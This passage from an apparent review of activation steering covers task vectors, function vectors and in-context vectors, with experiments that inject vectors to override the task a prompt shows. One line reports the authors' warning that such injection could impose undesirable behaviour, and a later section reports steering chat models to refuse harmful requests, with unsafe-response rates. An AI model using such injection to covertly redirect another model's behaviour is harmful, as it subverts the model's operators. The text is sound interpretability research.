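The two-run procedure shows that a model can answer without access to the demonstrations in its later layers. In an ordinary run it does have access, and it might use it. To find out, Hendel and colleagues gave the model demonstrations of one task and patched in the vector for another task with the same kind of input:

| Task in the prompt | Task of the injected vector | Accuracy on the prompt's task, no injection | Accuracy on the injected task |
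|---|---|---|---|
| Next letter | To uppercase | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Last item of a list | First item of a list | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Present to past tense | Present tense to "-ing" form | 0.96 | 0.95 |

Given a prompt of pairs like "go → went", the model nearly always produced the "-ing" form instead of the past tense. Hendel and colleagues conclude that the model relies mainly on the vector and largely ignores the demonstrations.

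The verb pair supports this best, because models almost never produce the "-ing" form from a bare verb and an arrow. The list pair is less convincing. LLaMA 13B picks the first item 77% of the time with no demonstrations, so erasing the vector for "last item" might produce much the same result. For the two pairs other than the verb pair, accuracy on the injected task was well below 0.95, and Hendel and colleagues suggest that the demonstrations may still have interfered. The experiment also tested only three pairs. *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations* (2024) later reported a similar result in models that process both images and text, where patching in a vector taken from a written instruction could impose a new task.

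This is the experiment most relevant to steering, because it makes a model act contrary to what its prompt indicates. Hendel and colleagues used it only to test their account of in-context learning.

### Words in the vector

Hendel and colleagues also applied the logit lens to $\theta$. For the capitals task in LLaMA 13B, the top ten words included "capital" and "cities". For the previous-letter task they included "alphabet" and "preceding", and for French to English they included "English", with "translate" a little further down. None of these words had appeared in the prompts, so Hendel and colleagues took them as evidence that the vector carries the meaning of the task.

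The other models support this less well. In GPT-J, the capitals vector gave "London", "Paris" and "Berlin", which are possible answers rather than descriptions of the task. Its top words for the "-ing" task were "getting", "storing" and "working". In Pythia 12B, the top words for the same task were mostly fragments and common words such as "in", "t" and "and", yet the vector produced the right form 86% of the time. A task vector can evidently work without raising the scores of any relevant words, which suggests that much of its effect depends on how later layers process it.

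### Vector arithmetic in the MLP layers

A few months earlier, *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) had described another vector that carries a function. In word2vec, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector, subtracting the vector for "Poland" from the one for "Warsaw" and adding the one for "China" gives a result close to the vector for "Beijing". Merullo and colleagues found that GPT2-Medium, a 24-layer model, does something similar when it recalls a capital.

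Merullo and colleagues gave the model one demonstration, asked for the capital of Poland and applied the logit lens at each layer. The top word was "Poland" for several layers, then changed abruptly to "Warsaw" at layer 19 and stayed there. The change came from the output of that layer's MLP, which they recorded as $\vec o_{city}$. The model seemed to fetch the argument of a function before applying the function.

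They then ran the model on a meaningless prompt that repeated the words "table mug free China", which makes "China" the top prediction but gives no hint about capitals. They replaced the MLP outputs in the last six layers with $\vec o_{city}$. Across many countries, the right capital rose from about 10th to 3rd in the model's ranking of next words, and it came first 21.3% of the time. The uppercasing vector put the right word first in 53.5% of cases, and the past-tense vector did so in 7.8%. In GPT-J, uppercasing worked well again, but the other two effects were weaker.

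Because this replaces every remaining MLP, the vector must act almost directly on the output scores, like the fixed boost to capitals' names in the first section's "France" example. This kind of arithmetic suits relations in which each input has its own output. Merullo and colleagues tested three relations without this property, including a person's nationality, and found no sign of the mechanism.

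Task vectors work for relations of that kind. In LLaMA 13B, they gave 76% accuracy on people's native languages and 70% on the continents of places, compared with 88% and 80% from demonstrations. The comparison with word2vec-style arithmetic is not decisive because the models differ, but such arithmetic probably can't explain all task vectors. A task vector also enters at an earlier stage, before the model has moved information about the query to the arrow.

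The two findings could still describe successive steps in one process, in which the task vector specifies the relation and later MLPs supply the fact. Merullo and colleagues have some evidence for the second step. They removed 24 MLPs from BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model, and tested it on naming an object's colour. Accuracy fell by 73% when the model had to capitalise the colour word, but by only 17% when it could copy the word from the prompt. Hendel and colleagues called the two findings complementary and left the connection to future work.

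### Harder tasks and newer models

Hendel and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks were simple and that harder ones, such as arithmetic reasoning, might need more than one vector. Later results support this. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Distributed Rule Vectors is A Key Mechanism*, confirmed the capitals result in LLaMA 7B, but patching barely beat chance when the model had to infer from several demonstrations how long a string must be to count as long. Li, Campbell and colleagues found that task vectors worked for 12 of 14 simple tasks, and the two exceptions both involved counting. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) offers a theory of these limits.

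*Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators* (Xiong, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) also tested task vectors on longer answers. Qwen3 8B scored 94.5% on uppercasing with the vector and 100% with eight demonstrations. On reversing a sequence, it scored only 9.4% with the vector and 67.2% with eight demonstrations. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it scored 58.8% with no demonstrations, 73.7% with the vector and 90.8% with demonstrations. Llama 3.1 8B gained less from the vector on GSM8K, rising from 37.9% to 41.3%, and reached 80.1% with demonstrations.

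The tasks tested in 2023 also don't establish whether the model learns a new task from the prompt. A model trained on most of the internet can already translate French and name the world's capitals, so $\theta$ might only select a task it learned during training. *What Do Language Models Learn in Context?* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2024) reports counterexamples to pure selection in text classification, and its evidence favours the view that models combine tasks they learned during training. Both accounts are compatible with the split into $\mathcal{A}$ and $f$, which doesn't specify what the hypothesis class contains.

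Hendel and colleagues also say they do not explain how the model forms or uses the task vector. Because they recorded the whole residual stream, their method can't show which components matter. Todd and colleagues looked for the individual attention heads that carry the task. *Scaling sparse feature circuit finding for in-context learning* (2025) credits them with discovering task vectors independently.

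## Function vectors, October 2023

In the same month as Hendel and colleagues, Todd and colleagues at Northeastern University published a method that traces the demonstrated task to a small number of attention heads. They too started from the whole residual stream, averaged over many prompts. Adding that average made GPT-J produce the right antonym only about a quarter of the time, so they looked for a better method.

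An average over antonym prompts keeps the relation between the words, but also everything else the prompts share, such as the question-and-answer template and anything the model computes at the end of every prompt. The residual stream of a zero-shot prompt already holds some of this, and adding a second copy may do more harm than good. Steering researchers tried mean-centring, which subtracts a general average from the vector. Todd and colleagues instead split the stream into its parts and kept only a few of them.

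"Function Vectors in Large Language Models" searched only among attention heads, because the demonstrations are at earlier positions in the prompt and an MLP at the last token can't read information from those positions.

### Measuring one head's contribution

For each task $t$, they collected 100 prompts with ten demonstrations each, keeping only prompts on which the model ranked the right answer first. They recorded the output of every head at the last token and averaged it over this set of prompts, $P_t$:

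$$\bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j} = \frac{1}{|P_t|}\sum_{p\in P_t} a_{\ell j}(p)$$

As before, $a_{\ell j}(p)$ is what head $j$ in layer $\ell$ adds to the residual stream on prompt $p$. The words differ from prompt to prompt, so averaging over prompts for one task, such as antonyms, mostly cancels the effects of individual words and leaves the head's typical output on that task.

Next they ran the model on a shuffled-label prompt $\tilde p$, which no longer shows the task, and overwrote the output of one head with its average from the proper prompts. The causal indirect effect (CIE) of the head is the resulting change in the probability of the right answer $y$:

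$$\mathrm{CIE}(a_{\ell j}\mid\tilde p) = f\left(\tilde p \mid a_{\ell j} := \bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j}\right)[y] - f(\tilde p)[y]$$

Here $f(\tilde p)[y]$ is the probability that the model gives to $y$. The name comes from causal mediation analysis, a statistical method for measuring how much of a cause's effect passes through one intermediate variable. In this case, the cause is a set of correct demonstrations, and the intermediate variable is the output of a single head.

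As an invented example, suppose the prompt is "hot → late, tall → cold, early → short, happy →" and the model gives "sad" a probability of 0.12. Overwriting one head's output raises the probability to 0.20, an effect of 0.08. If overwriting the same head's output on another shuffled antonym prompt raises the right answer's probability from 0.30 to 0.32, the effect there is 0.02, and the head's average effect for antonyms is 0.05.

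Todd and colleagues averaged over tasks as well, which gives the average indirect effect (AIE):

$$\mathrm{AIE}(a_{\ell j}) = \frac{c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_n}{n}$$

Here $c_t$ is the head's average CIE on the shuffled-label prompts for task $t$, and $n$ is the number of tasks. If the invented head averages 0.05 on antonyms and 0.03 on capitals, its AIE over those two tasks is 0.04. The actual calculation for GPT-J used 18 tasks and 25 shuffled prompts per task. It excluded tasks on which the model, given ten demonstrations, did no better than always giving the most common answer.

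This measure favours heads that carry the relation itself. A shuffled-label prompt already shows the format and the kind of word that should come next, so a head that supplies only those things adds little. The effects are small, however, and no head carries the task alone. The most influential head in GPT-J has an AIE of about 0.053, and the maximum is about 0.047 in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and 0.037 in the 70-billion-parameter version.

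### Summing the top heads

The function vector for task $t$ is the sum of the average outputs of the heads with the highest AIE, a set written $\mathcal A$:

$$v_t = \sum_{a_{\ell j}\in\mathcal A}\bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j}$$

Todd and colleagues used 10 heads in GPT-J, because accuracy on most tasks rose little beyond about that number. For larger models, they increased the number roughly in proportion to the model's total number of heads: 20 in the smallest Llama 2, 50 in the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 and in GPT-NeoX, and 100 in the largest Llama 2. Each number is about 2 to 3% of the model's heads.

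Within one model, the set $\mathcal A$ of heads is the same for every task, so the antonym vector and the capitals vector differ only in what those heads typically output on the two kinds of prompt. Using one set for every task is a strong assumption, since it could leave out a head that matters a lot for one task and not at all for the rest. When the results are separated by task, though, mostly the same heads have the largest effects.

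Most of the ten heads in GPT-J are in the early-middle layers, and at the last token they attend mostly to the outputs of the demonstrations (the words after the arrows in the antonym prompt above). Induction heads behave similarly. They attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, which lets the model continue a repeated sequence. To test whether the ten were induction heads, Todd and colleagues gave GPT-J repeated sequences of random tokens. Only three of the ten showed this attention pattern strongly. Induction heads therefore contribute to function vectors, but copying a repeated sequence does not describe well what most of the ten do.

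Using a single sum also means adding some heads' outputs at a different layer from their own. One of the three heads just mentioned is in layer 24 of GPT-J, yet the main experiments add the whole vector at layer 9. Todd and colleagues justify this by noting that all heads add their outputs to the same residual stream, and that other researchers had swapped adjacent layers of a transformer with little effect. Layers 9 and 24 are far apart, so they also tried adding each head's average output at its own layer. On zero-shot prompts this worked about as well for most tasks, worse for translation into French and better for the past tense.

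That variant has the same form as the truthfulness intervention of Li, Patel and colleagues, except that it adds each head's average output on a task instead of a direction that separates true from false answers.

### Accuracy without usable demonstrations

The main test covers six tasks: giving antonyms, capitalising words, naming countries' capitals, translating English into French, forming the past tense and forming plurals. Todd and colleagues added each vector, unscaled, at the last token, about a third of the way through the model's layers. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

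| Model | Vector added | Shuffled-label prompts | Zero-shot prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | None | 39.1 | 5.5 |
| GPT-J | Average state | 79.5 | 9.5 |
| GPT-J | Function vector | 90.8 | 57.5 |
| GPT-NeoX | None | 32.5 | 6.7 |
| GPT-NeoX | Function vector | 90.7 | 57.1 |
| Llama 2 70B | None | 52.3 | 8.2 |
| Llama 2 70B | Function vector | 96.5 | 83.8 |

The average state did well on shuffled-label prompts but failed almost completely on zero-shot prompts. Presumably it contains enough information about the relation to help when the prompt supplies the format, but too much other information to work on its own. The comparison may be slightly unfair to the average state, because the table uses one fixed layer and the average state reached 24.3% on antonyms at layer 12. The function vector still scored about twice that.

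Scores varied widely across the six tasks. In a separate table for GPT-J, the function vector scored 83.2% on capitals, 70.5% on capitalising, 48.2% on antonyms, 47.0% on plurals, 44.7% on French and 19.7% on the past tense. On zero-shot prompts for 34 further tasks, GPT-J averaged 46.1% and the largest Llama 2 averaged 74.2%. In GPT-J, the vector had little effect on synonyms, naming an athlete's sport, classifying the sentiment of film reviews or changing a first letter to lower case.

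In nearly all their experiments, Todd and colleagues tested only queries that the model had already answered correctly after ten demonstrations, so the 57.5% is a percentage of those queries. If a model could name only 60 of 100 capitals after ten demonstrations, a score of 80% would mean 48 capitals. The filter makes sense for testing whether the vector reproduces in-context learning, since a vector can hardly supply a fact that the model lacks. When they removed the filter in GPT-J, accuracy fell slightly on a few tasks and otherwise stayed about the same. If an answer had several tokens, they checked only the first token.

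Function vectors also work, though less well, on prompt templates other than the one that produced them. GPT-J's vectors came from prompts that mark each query with "Q:" and each answer with "A:". On 20 other templates, with markers such as "input" and "output" or "x" and "f(x)", the vectors raised zero-shot accuracy from 6.2% to 40.0%. This gain rules out that the vectors mainly encode the punctuation.

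Results on newer models are much less consistent. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested function vectors on 36 models from 14 families, using 11 tasks of the same simple kind. They compared the accuracy each vector produced with the model's accuracy after five demonstrations. With strength 1 and few heads, close to the original settings, the vector reached 90% of the five-demonstration accuracy in only 20% of model-task combinations, even when they tried every layer. Searching over up to 1,024 heads and strengths from 0.5 to 64 raised that share to 52%. In about a quarter of combinations, no setting they tried reached even half of the five-demonstration accuracy.

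The search gave mixed support to the claim that a few heads carry the task. Grammar tasks, factual tasks and translation into English worked best with relatively few heads, while translation out of English improved with 64 or 128. For capitals in Mistral 7B v0.3, the vector had no useful effect until it included 128 of the model's 1,024 heads, and it kept improving up to 512, which is half of all heads and too many to call a small mechanism. Da Silva and colleagues could not find an architectural difference that explains which models respond, so the safest reading is that the 2023 results hold for GPT-J, GPT-NeoX and Llama 2 and transfer to some later models.

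### Opposites in ordinary sentences

The prompts described so far all look like exercises. Todd and colleagues also tested the antonym vector in ordinary sentences. They put single words into the sentences, added the vector at the last token and at every token GPT-J then generated, and checked whether the correct antonym appeared within five tokens.

| Sentence to continue | GPT-J alone | With antonym vector |
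|---|---|---|
| The word "x", means | 1.5% | 55.2% |
| When I think of the word "x", it usually means | 0.3% | 67.7% |
| When I think of x, I usually | 0.0% | 61.1% |
| A sentence about looking x up in a dictionary | 2.7% | 46.0% |
| The word x can be understood as a synonym for | 2.4% | 52.7% |

GPT-J has no reason to give an antonym in any of these sentences, so the low baseline doesn't measure its ability to do so. The sentence in the last row calls for a synonym, but more than half the time the vector made the model give an opposite, such as "correct" for "erroneous" or "heal" for "injure". Hendel and colleagues had also overridden a task in the prompt, but they erased the last token's state to do it. Todd and colleagues keep that state, and the vector still overrides whatever the model had computed about synonyms. Apart from the origin of the vector, this is hard to distinguish from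 activation steering. Todd and colleagues warn that others could use the method to inject functions that cause undesirable behaviour.

Other vectors worked in sentences too. Given a sentence about what to visit in Italy, GPT-J recommended Florence, but with the capitals vector it recommended Rome. Across many countries, the capital appeared in 70.4% of continuations of that sentence with the vector, up from 23.2% without it. The text was sometimes worse with the vector. GPT-J called Rome the largest city in the world and repeated itself about the beauty of Castries in Saint Lucia.

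The demonstrations for the French vector were pairs of single words, but the vector often affected more than one word. After translating "link" as "lien", GPT-J continued the sentence in French. Todd and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the vector captures more than the original task. A simpler explanation may be enough, since the vector was present at every generated token and could have pushed each new word towards French. Either way, a vector from a functional task produced a lasting change in the style of the text, which is the kind of effect steering researchers look for.

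### Why a function vector is unlikely to be a word offset

Todd and colleagues argue, with several pieces of evidence, that a function vector triggers a computation in later layers, much as a program can pass around a reference to a function and run the function later. If they are right, a function vector does more than the word arithmetic that Merullo and colleagues had found.

Function vectors work best when added in the early and middle layers, and their effect drops to almost nothing about two thirds of the way up. In the largest Llama 2, which has 80 layers, the sharp drop comes after layer 48. The direct effect of an added vector, the fixed change in each token's score described in the first section, hardly depends on the layer where it is added, because the residual stream carries the vector to the output. If the direct effect explained the results, adding the vector near the top would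 also work. It doesn't, so the success at lower layers must come from what the layers in between do with the vector. Merullo and colleagues found the opposite pattern, with vectors that worked in late layers and had little effect in early ones.

Antonyms provide an argument that needs no experiment. Suppose some fixed offset $v$ turned the embedding of every word into the embedding of its opposite. Then

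$$\text{big} + v = \text{small}, \qquad \text{small} + v = \text{big},$$

and adding the two equations gives $2v=0$. The offset is zero, and "big" and "small" are the same word. The argument extends to any task that runs in a circle. Moving seven days forward from Monday leads back to Monday, so an offset for "next day" would have to satisfy $7v=0$. Yet with the appropriate function vectors GPT-J gave "Monday" after "Sunday", "a" after "z", and "Saturday" as the item before "Sunday".

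One might object that the model doesn't have to work by moving embeddings. Perhaps the vector raises the scores of certain words by a fixed amount and the prompt does the rest. Write $s_q(w)$ for the score the model gives word $w$ on query $q$ without the vector, and $b(w)$ for the fixed boost. To get both answers right by outscoring a repetition of the query, the model needs

$$s_{\text{big}}(\text{small}) + b(\text{small}) > s_{\text{big}}(\text{big}) + b(\text{big})$$

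$$s_{\text{small}}(\text{big}) + b(\text{big}) > s_{\text{small}}(\text{small}) + b(\text{small})$$

Adding these cancels every $b$ and leaves

$$s_{\text{big}}(\text{small}) + s_{\text{small}}(\text{big}) > s_{\text{big}}(\text{big}) + s_{\text{small}}(\text{small})$$

So a fixed boost can produce both opposites only if the model already scored opposites higher than repetitions across the two queries combined. In the few zero-shot outputs that Todd and colleagues print for days, months and letters, GPT-J usually repeats the query. If it does the same with adjectives, a fixed boost cannot explain the antonym vector.

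In their remaining test, Todd and colleagues checked whether the words a function vector decodes to account for its effect. Under the logit lens, the capitals vector gives "Moscow", "Bangkok", "Paris", "London" and "Madrid", and the plural vector gives plural nouns. The antonym vector gives words about reversal, such as "negate" and "counterpart", while the French vector gives fragments. To test whether these words were enough, they optimised new vectors to decode to the same distribution over words, matching either only the top 100 tokens or all of them, and added these vectors to zero-shot prompts.

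| Task | Function vector | Rebuilt from top 100 tokens | Rebuilt from all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 48.2% | 4.8% | 39.6% |
| Capitalising | 70.5% | 5.7% | 51.5% |
| Capitals | 83.2% | 58.1% | 29.0% |
| English to French | 44.7% | 4.8% | 42.0% |
| Past tense | 19.7% | 4.4% | 6.8% |
| Plurals | 47.0% | 23.3% | 27.4% |

The top 100 tokens recover nearly none of the accuracy for antonyms, capitalising and French. For capital cities they recover over two thirds, so part of that vector's effect may well come from favouring the names of cities. The vectors in the last column, which match the scores of all the tokens, often work, but this doesn't show that the function vector operates through words. GPT-J has about 50,000 tokens and its vectors have only a few thousand entries, so a vector that matches every token's score has little freedom to differ from the original.

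More direct evidence comes from the words the vector promotes, which change with the query. For South Africa, the capitals vector most increased the log-probability of the first token of "Pretoria", by 4.7, followed by tokens that begin the names of other South African cities. For Syria, "Damascus" gained 4.9 and "Aleppo" 3.8. London, one of the top words in the vector itself, gained only 1.3 for South Africa and 2.2 for Syria. For "wolf", GPT-J failed to produce the French "loup", but the first token of that word gained more than any other token. These are selected examples, but they show that the model uses the query, since a fixed boost would favour the same words every time.

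Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, repeated the decoding test on 12 tasks in versions of Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Mistral 7B. Even vectors that gave over 90% accuracy on plurals or the past tense decoded to unrelated fragments, and correct answers made up at most 3.5% of the top 50 tokens on average. The vectors also tended to work best in early layers. This fits the view that they trigger a computation, but Nadaf used differences in means over the whole stream instead of sums of selected heads. The prompts also named the task, as in "What is the antonym of X?", so the vector may have done little more than push the model to answer directly.

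Nadaf makes the stronger claim that the steered answer can remain unreadable at intermediate layers. For capitals in Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy reached 88%, but in steered runs the correct token was in the logit lens's top ten at most 7.8% of the time. At the last layer, the logit lens is the model's prediction of the next token, so a correct answer ought to be readable there. The scoring probably explains much of the gap, because Nadaf accepted an answer anywhere in the first five generated tokens, while the lens shows only the next one.

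### Adding and subtracting functions

If function vectors stand for operations, it might be possible to build new operations out of them. Todd and colleagues tried this with lists such as "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France". They extracted vectors for three tasks: copy the first item (Italy), give the capital of the first item (Rome) and copy the last item (France). From these they built a vector for a fourth task, giving the capital of the last item (Paris):

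$$v_{\text{Last-Capital}} = v_{\text{Last-Copy}} + v_{\text{First-Capital}} - v_{\text{First-Copy}}$$

The reasoning is simple if each vector splits into a part for the position and a part for the operation. Then

$$(\text{last}+\text{copy}) + (\text{first}+\text{capital}) - (\text{first}+\text{copy}) = \text{last}+\text{capital}$$

This is more demanding than adding two personality vectors, because the model must apply one operation to the result of the other. Two personality vectors only have to affect the same text at once.

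The table shows GPT-J's accuracy on eight such tasks. Unlike the main results, these figures include every query, even those the model gets wrong in context.

| Task on the last item | Ten demonstrations | Extracted vector | Composed vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of a country | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| Capitalise first letter | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| Company behind a product | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
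| Capitalise | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Past tense | 0.89 | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| Plural | 0.90 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| Antonym | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| English to French | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.06 |

For capitals, the composed vector scored four times as high as the vector extracted from demonstrations of the same task, and almost twice as high as prompting with the demonstrations themselves. This is probably because GPT-J has difficulty inferring "capital of the last item" from examples, so its heads encode the task poorly, while the three simpler tasks give cleaner vectors. The composed vector failed on French and antonyms, and did badly on the past tense and plurals, where GPT-J is about 90% accurate in context.

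The capitals result did not replicate in the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, where the extracted vector scored 0.73 and the composed one 0.37, against 0.86 with demonstrations. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the two vectors scored within 0.08 of each other on all eight tasks, and both beat ten demonstrations on capitals, with 0.91 and 0.94. Both failed again on French, where the extracted vector scored 0.13 and the composed one 0.17, compared with 0.84 in context. The selected heads in that model don't seem to carry enough of the combined task. The arithmetic is probably not the cause, since the extracted vector does no better than the composed one.

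## In-context vectors for style and safety, from November 2023

Todd and colleagues changed the style of GPT-J's text only as a side effect, when their French vector made the model continue in French. A month later, Sheng Liu, Haotian Ye, Lei Xing and James Zou at Stanford published *In-context Vectors* (2023), which describes a method meant for broad changes of that kind, such as making a sentence less toxic or more positive. The paper's subtitle describes improving in-context learning "through latent space steering", which presents the work as part of both literatures.

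### From pairs of sentences to one direction

The idea starts from a property of attention, which Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) restate in *Fractional Reasoning via Latent Steering Vectors Improves Inference Time Compute*, a later paper that includes all four original authors. Suppose demonstrations $P$ stand in front of a query $X$. An attention head at a query token divides its attention between them, so its output is a weighted average:

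$$\mu\,a(P) + (1-\mu)\,a(X) = a(X) + \mu\,[a(P) - a(X)]$$

Here $a(P)$ is what the head would output if it attended only to the demonstrations, $a(X)$ is the same for the query, and $\mu$ is the share of attention that goes to the demonstrations. The demonstrations therefore shift the head's output. This shift varies somewhat with the query token, because both $\mu$ and $a(P)$ depend on that token, so a fixed vector that is recorded once and added for every query can only approximate it.

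The recipe doesn't measure this shift, however. It looks for a direction that separates the two halves of each demonstration. Hazra, Layek and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Arithmetic*, reused the method to make chat models safer, and they give the steps as follows:

1. Collect $m$ pairs. In their case each pair is one harmful question, once with a harmful answer and once with a safe one.
2. Run the model on each half separately and record the residual stream at the last token after every layer. Join these states end to end. With 32 layers of 4,096 entries, the result has 131,072 entries.
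3. Subtract within each pair to get the differences $d_1,\dots,d_m$.
4. Find the direction $v$ that maximises $\frac{1}{m}\sum_i (v\cdot d_i)^2$. Liu, Chen and colleagues add the condition that $v$ has length 1.
5. Cut $v$ into one segment $v^l$ per layer. When the model runs on a new prompt, add $\alpha v^l$ to the stream at every layer and every token, then rescale each state to the length it had before.

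According to *Comparing Bottom-Up and Top-Down Steering Approaches on In-Context Learning Tasks* (Brumley, Kwon and colleagues, 2024), Liu, Ye, Xing and Zou used five pairs in the original experiments. When they tested detoxification and sentiment, they also appended the word "Paraphrase:" to the input. The prompt therefore specified the task, and the vector only had to determine how the sentence was reworded. A function vector's task is harder because the vector must convey the task itself.

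### A worked example

We can show the arithmetic with an invented model that has one layer and two entries per state. The first entry tracks civility and the second tracks formality, which we don't want to change.

| Pair | Toxic sentence | Polite rewrite | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | (4, 3) | (3, 2) |
| 2 | (0, 2) | (2, 2) | (2, 0) |

The direction (1, 0), which is pure civility, scores $(9+4)/2 = 6.5$ on the objective in step 4. The best unit vector is $(2,1)/\sqrt5$, or about (0.89, 0.45), which scores 8. The difference in means, (2.5, 1), points about five degrees away from the best direction and scores 7.95 after scaling to unit length.

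The two recipes give similar directions because $v$ is a weighted sum of the differences, in which $d_i$ has weight $v\cdot d_i$. Here pair 1 has twice the weight of pair 2, and $2(3,2)+(2,0)=(8,4)$ points the same way as (2, 1). A difference in means weights every pair equally. With only five pairs, one unusually large difference could dominate an in-context vector.

The objective squares the projections, so $-v$ also scores 8, and someone has to pick the sign that leads from toxic to polite. The objective also doesn't subtract the average difference, (2.5, 1). Ordinary principal component analysis would subtract it first, leaving (0.5, 1) and (−0.5, −1), and would return $(1,2)/\sqrt5$, a direction that is mostly formality.

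For a new state (1, 2) and a strength of $\sqrt5$, about 2.24, adding the vector gives $(1,2)+(2,1)=(3,3)$, and rescaling to the old length gives (1.58, 1.58). Civility rises from 1 to 1.58. Formality falls from 2 to 1.58, even though the vector points towards more formality, because rescaling shrinks the original state's contribution. As $\alpha$ grows, the state approaches $\lVert h\rVert v$, whatever its original direction. A strong in-context vector therefore acts more like a patch than an addition, because it gives the state at every prompt token nearly the same direction.

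A principal component may not be the best choice. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey, found seven papers that compared ways of getting a direction from contrasting activations. Difference in means performed best in six of them, and principal component analysis tended to do worse.

### Five recipes side by side

| Method | Source prompts | Token read | Component read | How combined | Where injected |
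|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation addition | One pair of contrasting prompts | Every token | Residual stream, one layer | One minus the other | Same layer, from the front of the prompt |
| Representation engineering | Many pairs that differ in one concept or instruction | Usually the last | Residual stream, each layer studied | First principal component of the differences | The layers it came from |
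| Task vector | Several demonstrations and a dummy query | Last | Residual stream, one layer | None, a single run is enough | Replaces the state at the last token, same layer |
| Function vector | Many prompts with ten demonstrations each | Last | Outputs of selected attention heads | Average for each head, then sum over heads | One layer, about a third of the way up, at the last token |
| In-context vector | Input-output pairs, each half read separately | Last | Residual stream, all layers joined | First principal direction of the differences | All layers, every token |

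Later papers don't always agree on where activation addition adds its vector. *ReFT* (2024), which proposes a trained form of activation editing, describes it as adding the vector at all positions, while *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes it as adding the vector at a single position. Neither description quite matches Turner and colleagues' procedure.

In-context vectors are computed from input-output pairs that demonstrate a task, similar to the prompts used for task and function vectors, but with the arithmetic of representation engineering. Zou and colleagues recommend applying principal component analysis to paired differences when the two halves of a pair differ only in the target concept. A toxic sentence and its polite rewrite fit that description well.

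Despite their name, in-context vectors take only their data from the in-context learning literature. The model reads one sentence at a time to produce them, so no in-context learning takes place. For a task vector or a function vector, by contrast, it reads several demonstrations in one prompt and works out the task.

This also limits the tasks that suit the method. Detoxification works because the output is the opposite of the input in the one respect that matters. Antonyms are a poor fit for the same reason that a fixed word offset can't represent them. The pairs "big, small" and "small, big" yield exactly opposite differences, so any direction is wrong for one of them. Classification is also an awkward fit. To include the method in a comparison, *Implicit In-context Learning* (2024) had to treat each text as the negative example and its label as the positive one.

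Brumley and colleagues had this problem when steering a model to capitalise words. Llama 2 Chat's accuracy was 25.9% with vectors from five pairs in the original format, slightly below its 28.8% without steering. They then put both halves of each pair into a question-and-answer template, with the right answer in one half and a few random words in the other, and accuracy rose to 66.5%. The new format contrasts answering correctly with answering at random, which is closer to what a functional task requires.

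### Toxicity and sentiment

For behavioural tasks, Brumley and colleagues used 1,057 toxic sentences and 1,000 one-star Yelp reviews, each paired with a rewrite by GPT-4. They left "Paraphrase:" out of the prompt so that the prompt would not help. With the question-and-answer template, in-context vectors raised the share of outputs with positive sentiment from 23.8% to 86.5%, and the share that passed a safety classifier from 67.2% to 96.2%. Function vectors did worse than no steering on both tasks in that test.

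These numbers overstate how well the in-context vector worked. Generation entropy, which falls as text repeats itself, dropped from 3.52 to 2.37 on sentiment and from 3.49 to 2.74 on toxicity. One steered answer to a toxic sentence was just "A:" repeated. Brumley and colleagues excluded the most repetitive outputs from the scores, but a safety classifier will also rate much of the milder nonsense as safe. When they went back to plain sentence pairs, the text became much more fluent and the steering somewhat weaker. Results on sentiment then varied widely with the choice of demonstrations, as one would expect if a few pairs can dominate the vector. The steering strength at which text broke down also differed a lot between tasks.

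A fairer test would compare methods at equal text quality. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) does something similar for other steering methods on Qwen2.5-7B. It tries each method at many strengths and compares toxicity at the strengths where the outputs are equally on topic.

It is also unclear whether a direction that produces a style is the only one that does. *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer* (2026) compared vectors extracted by hand with vectors predicted by a trained network. Both imitated an author's style about equally well, but their cosine similarity was between −0.03 and −0.05, about what two unrelated vectors would have. Neither kind is an in-context vector, but the result is a reason not to read much into a single principal direction just because it works.

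### Making chat models refuse harmful requests

Hazra and colleagues combined an in-context vector with a weight-space task vector. They fine-tuned a copy of the model on harmful answers and subtracted the largest 10% of the resulting weight changes from the original model. Then they computed an in-context vector from about 30 questions with harmful and safe answers. The table gives the percentage of responses that GPT-4 judged unsafe on AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests.

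| Model | Unchanged | In-context vector only | Weight subtraction only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat 7B | 19.8 | 14.6 | 12.9 | 6.2 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 61.0 | 44.2 | 39.8 | 24.2 |
| WizardMath 7B | 79.6 | 79.6 | 51.4 | 37.7 |
| LlamaMath | 56.7 | 49.8 | 20.0 | 15.6 |
| EvolCodeAlpaca | 92.2 | 88.1 | 62.1 | 51.5 |

The vector alone helped the two general chat models on all five test sets, though sometimes only slightly. On DangerousQA, for example, Llama 2 Chat went from 8.5% to 8.0%. The last three models had further fine-tuning for mathematics or code. For one of these, WizardMath, the vector alone made no difference on AdvBench and worsened results on three of the other four sets, for example from 63.0% to 68.3% on HarmfulQA. Adding a vector did help WizardMath after the weight subtraction. Perhaps the fine-tuned model no longer distinguished safe from harmful answers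 clearly enough to yield a useful direction, but Hazra and colleagues did not test that.

They did not search over settings, so better results may be possible. But one of the five test sets, NicheHazardQA, also supplied the questions for the vector. Their main baselines are partial versions of their own method, so it is unclear whether a safety instruction in the prompt would have worked as well. They report few side effects from the two stages together. Llama 2 Chat's score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell from 0.469 to 0.456, and the model refused 8.7% of harmless questions, down from 17.8%.

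### Images, and a vector for reasoning

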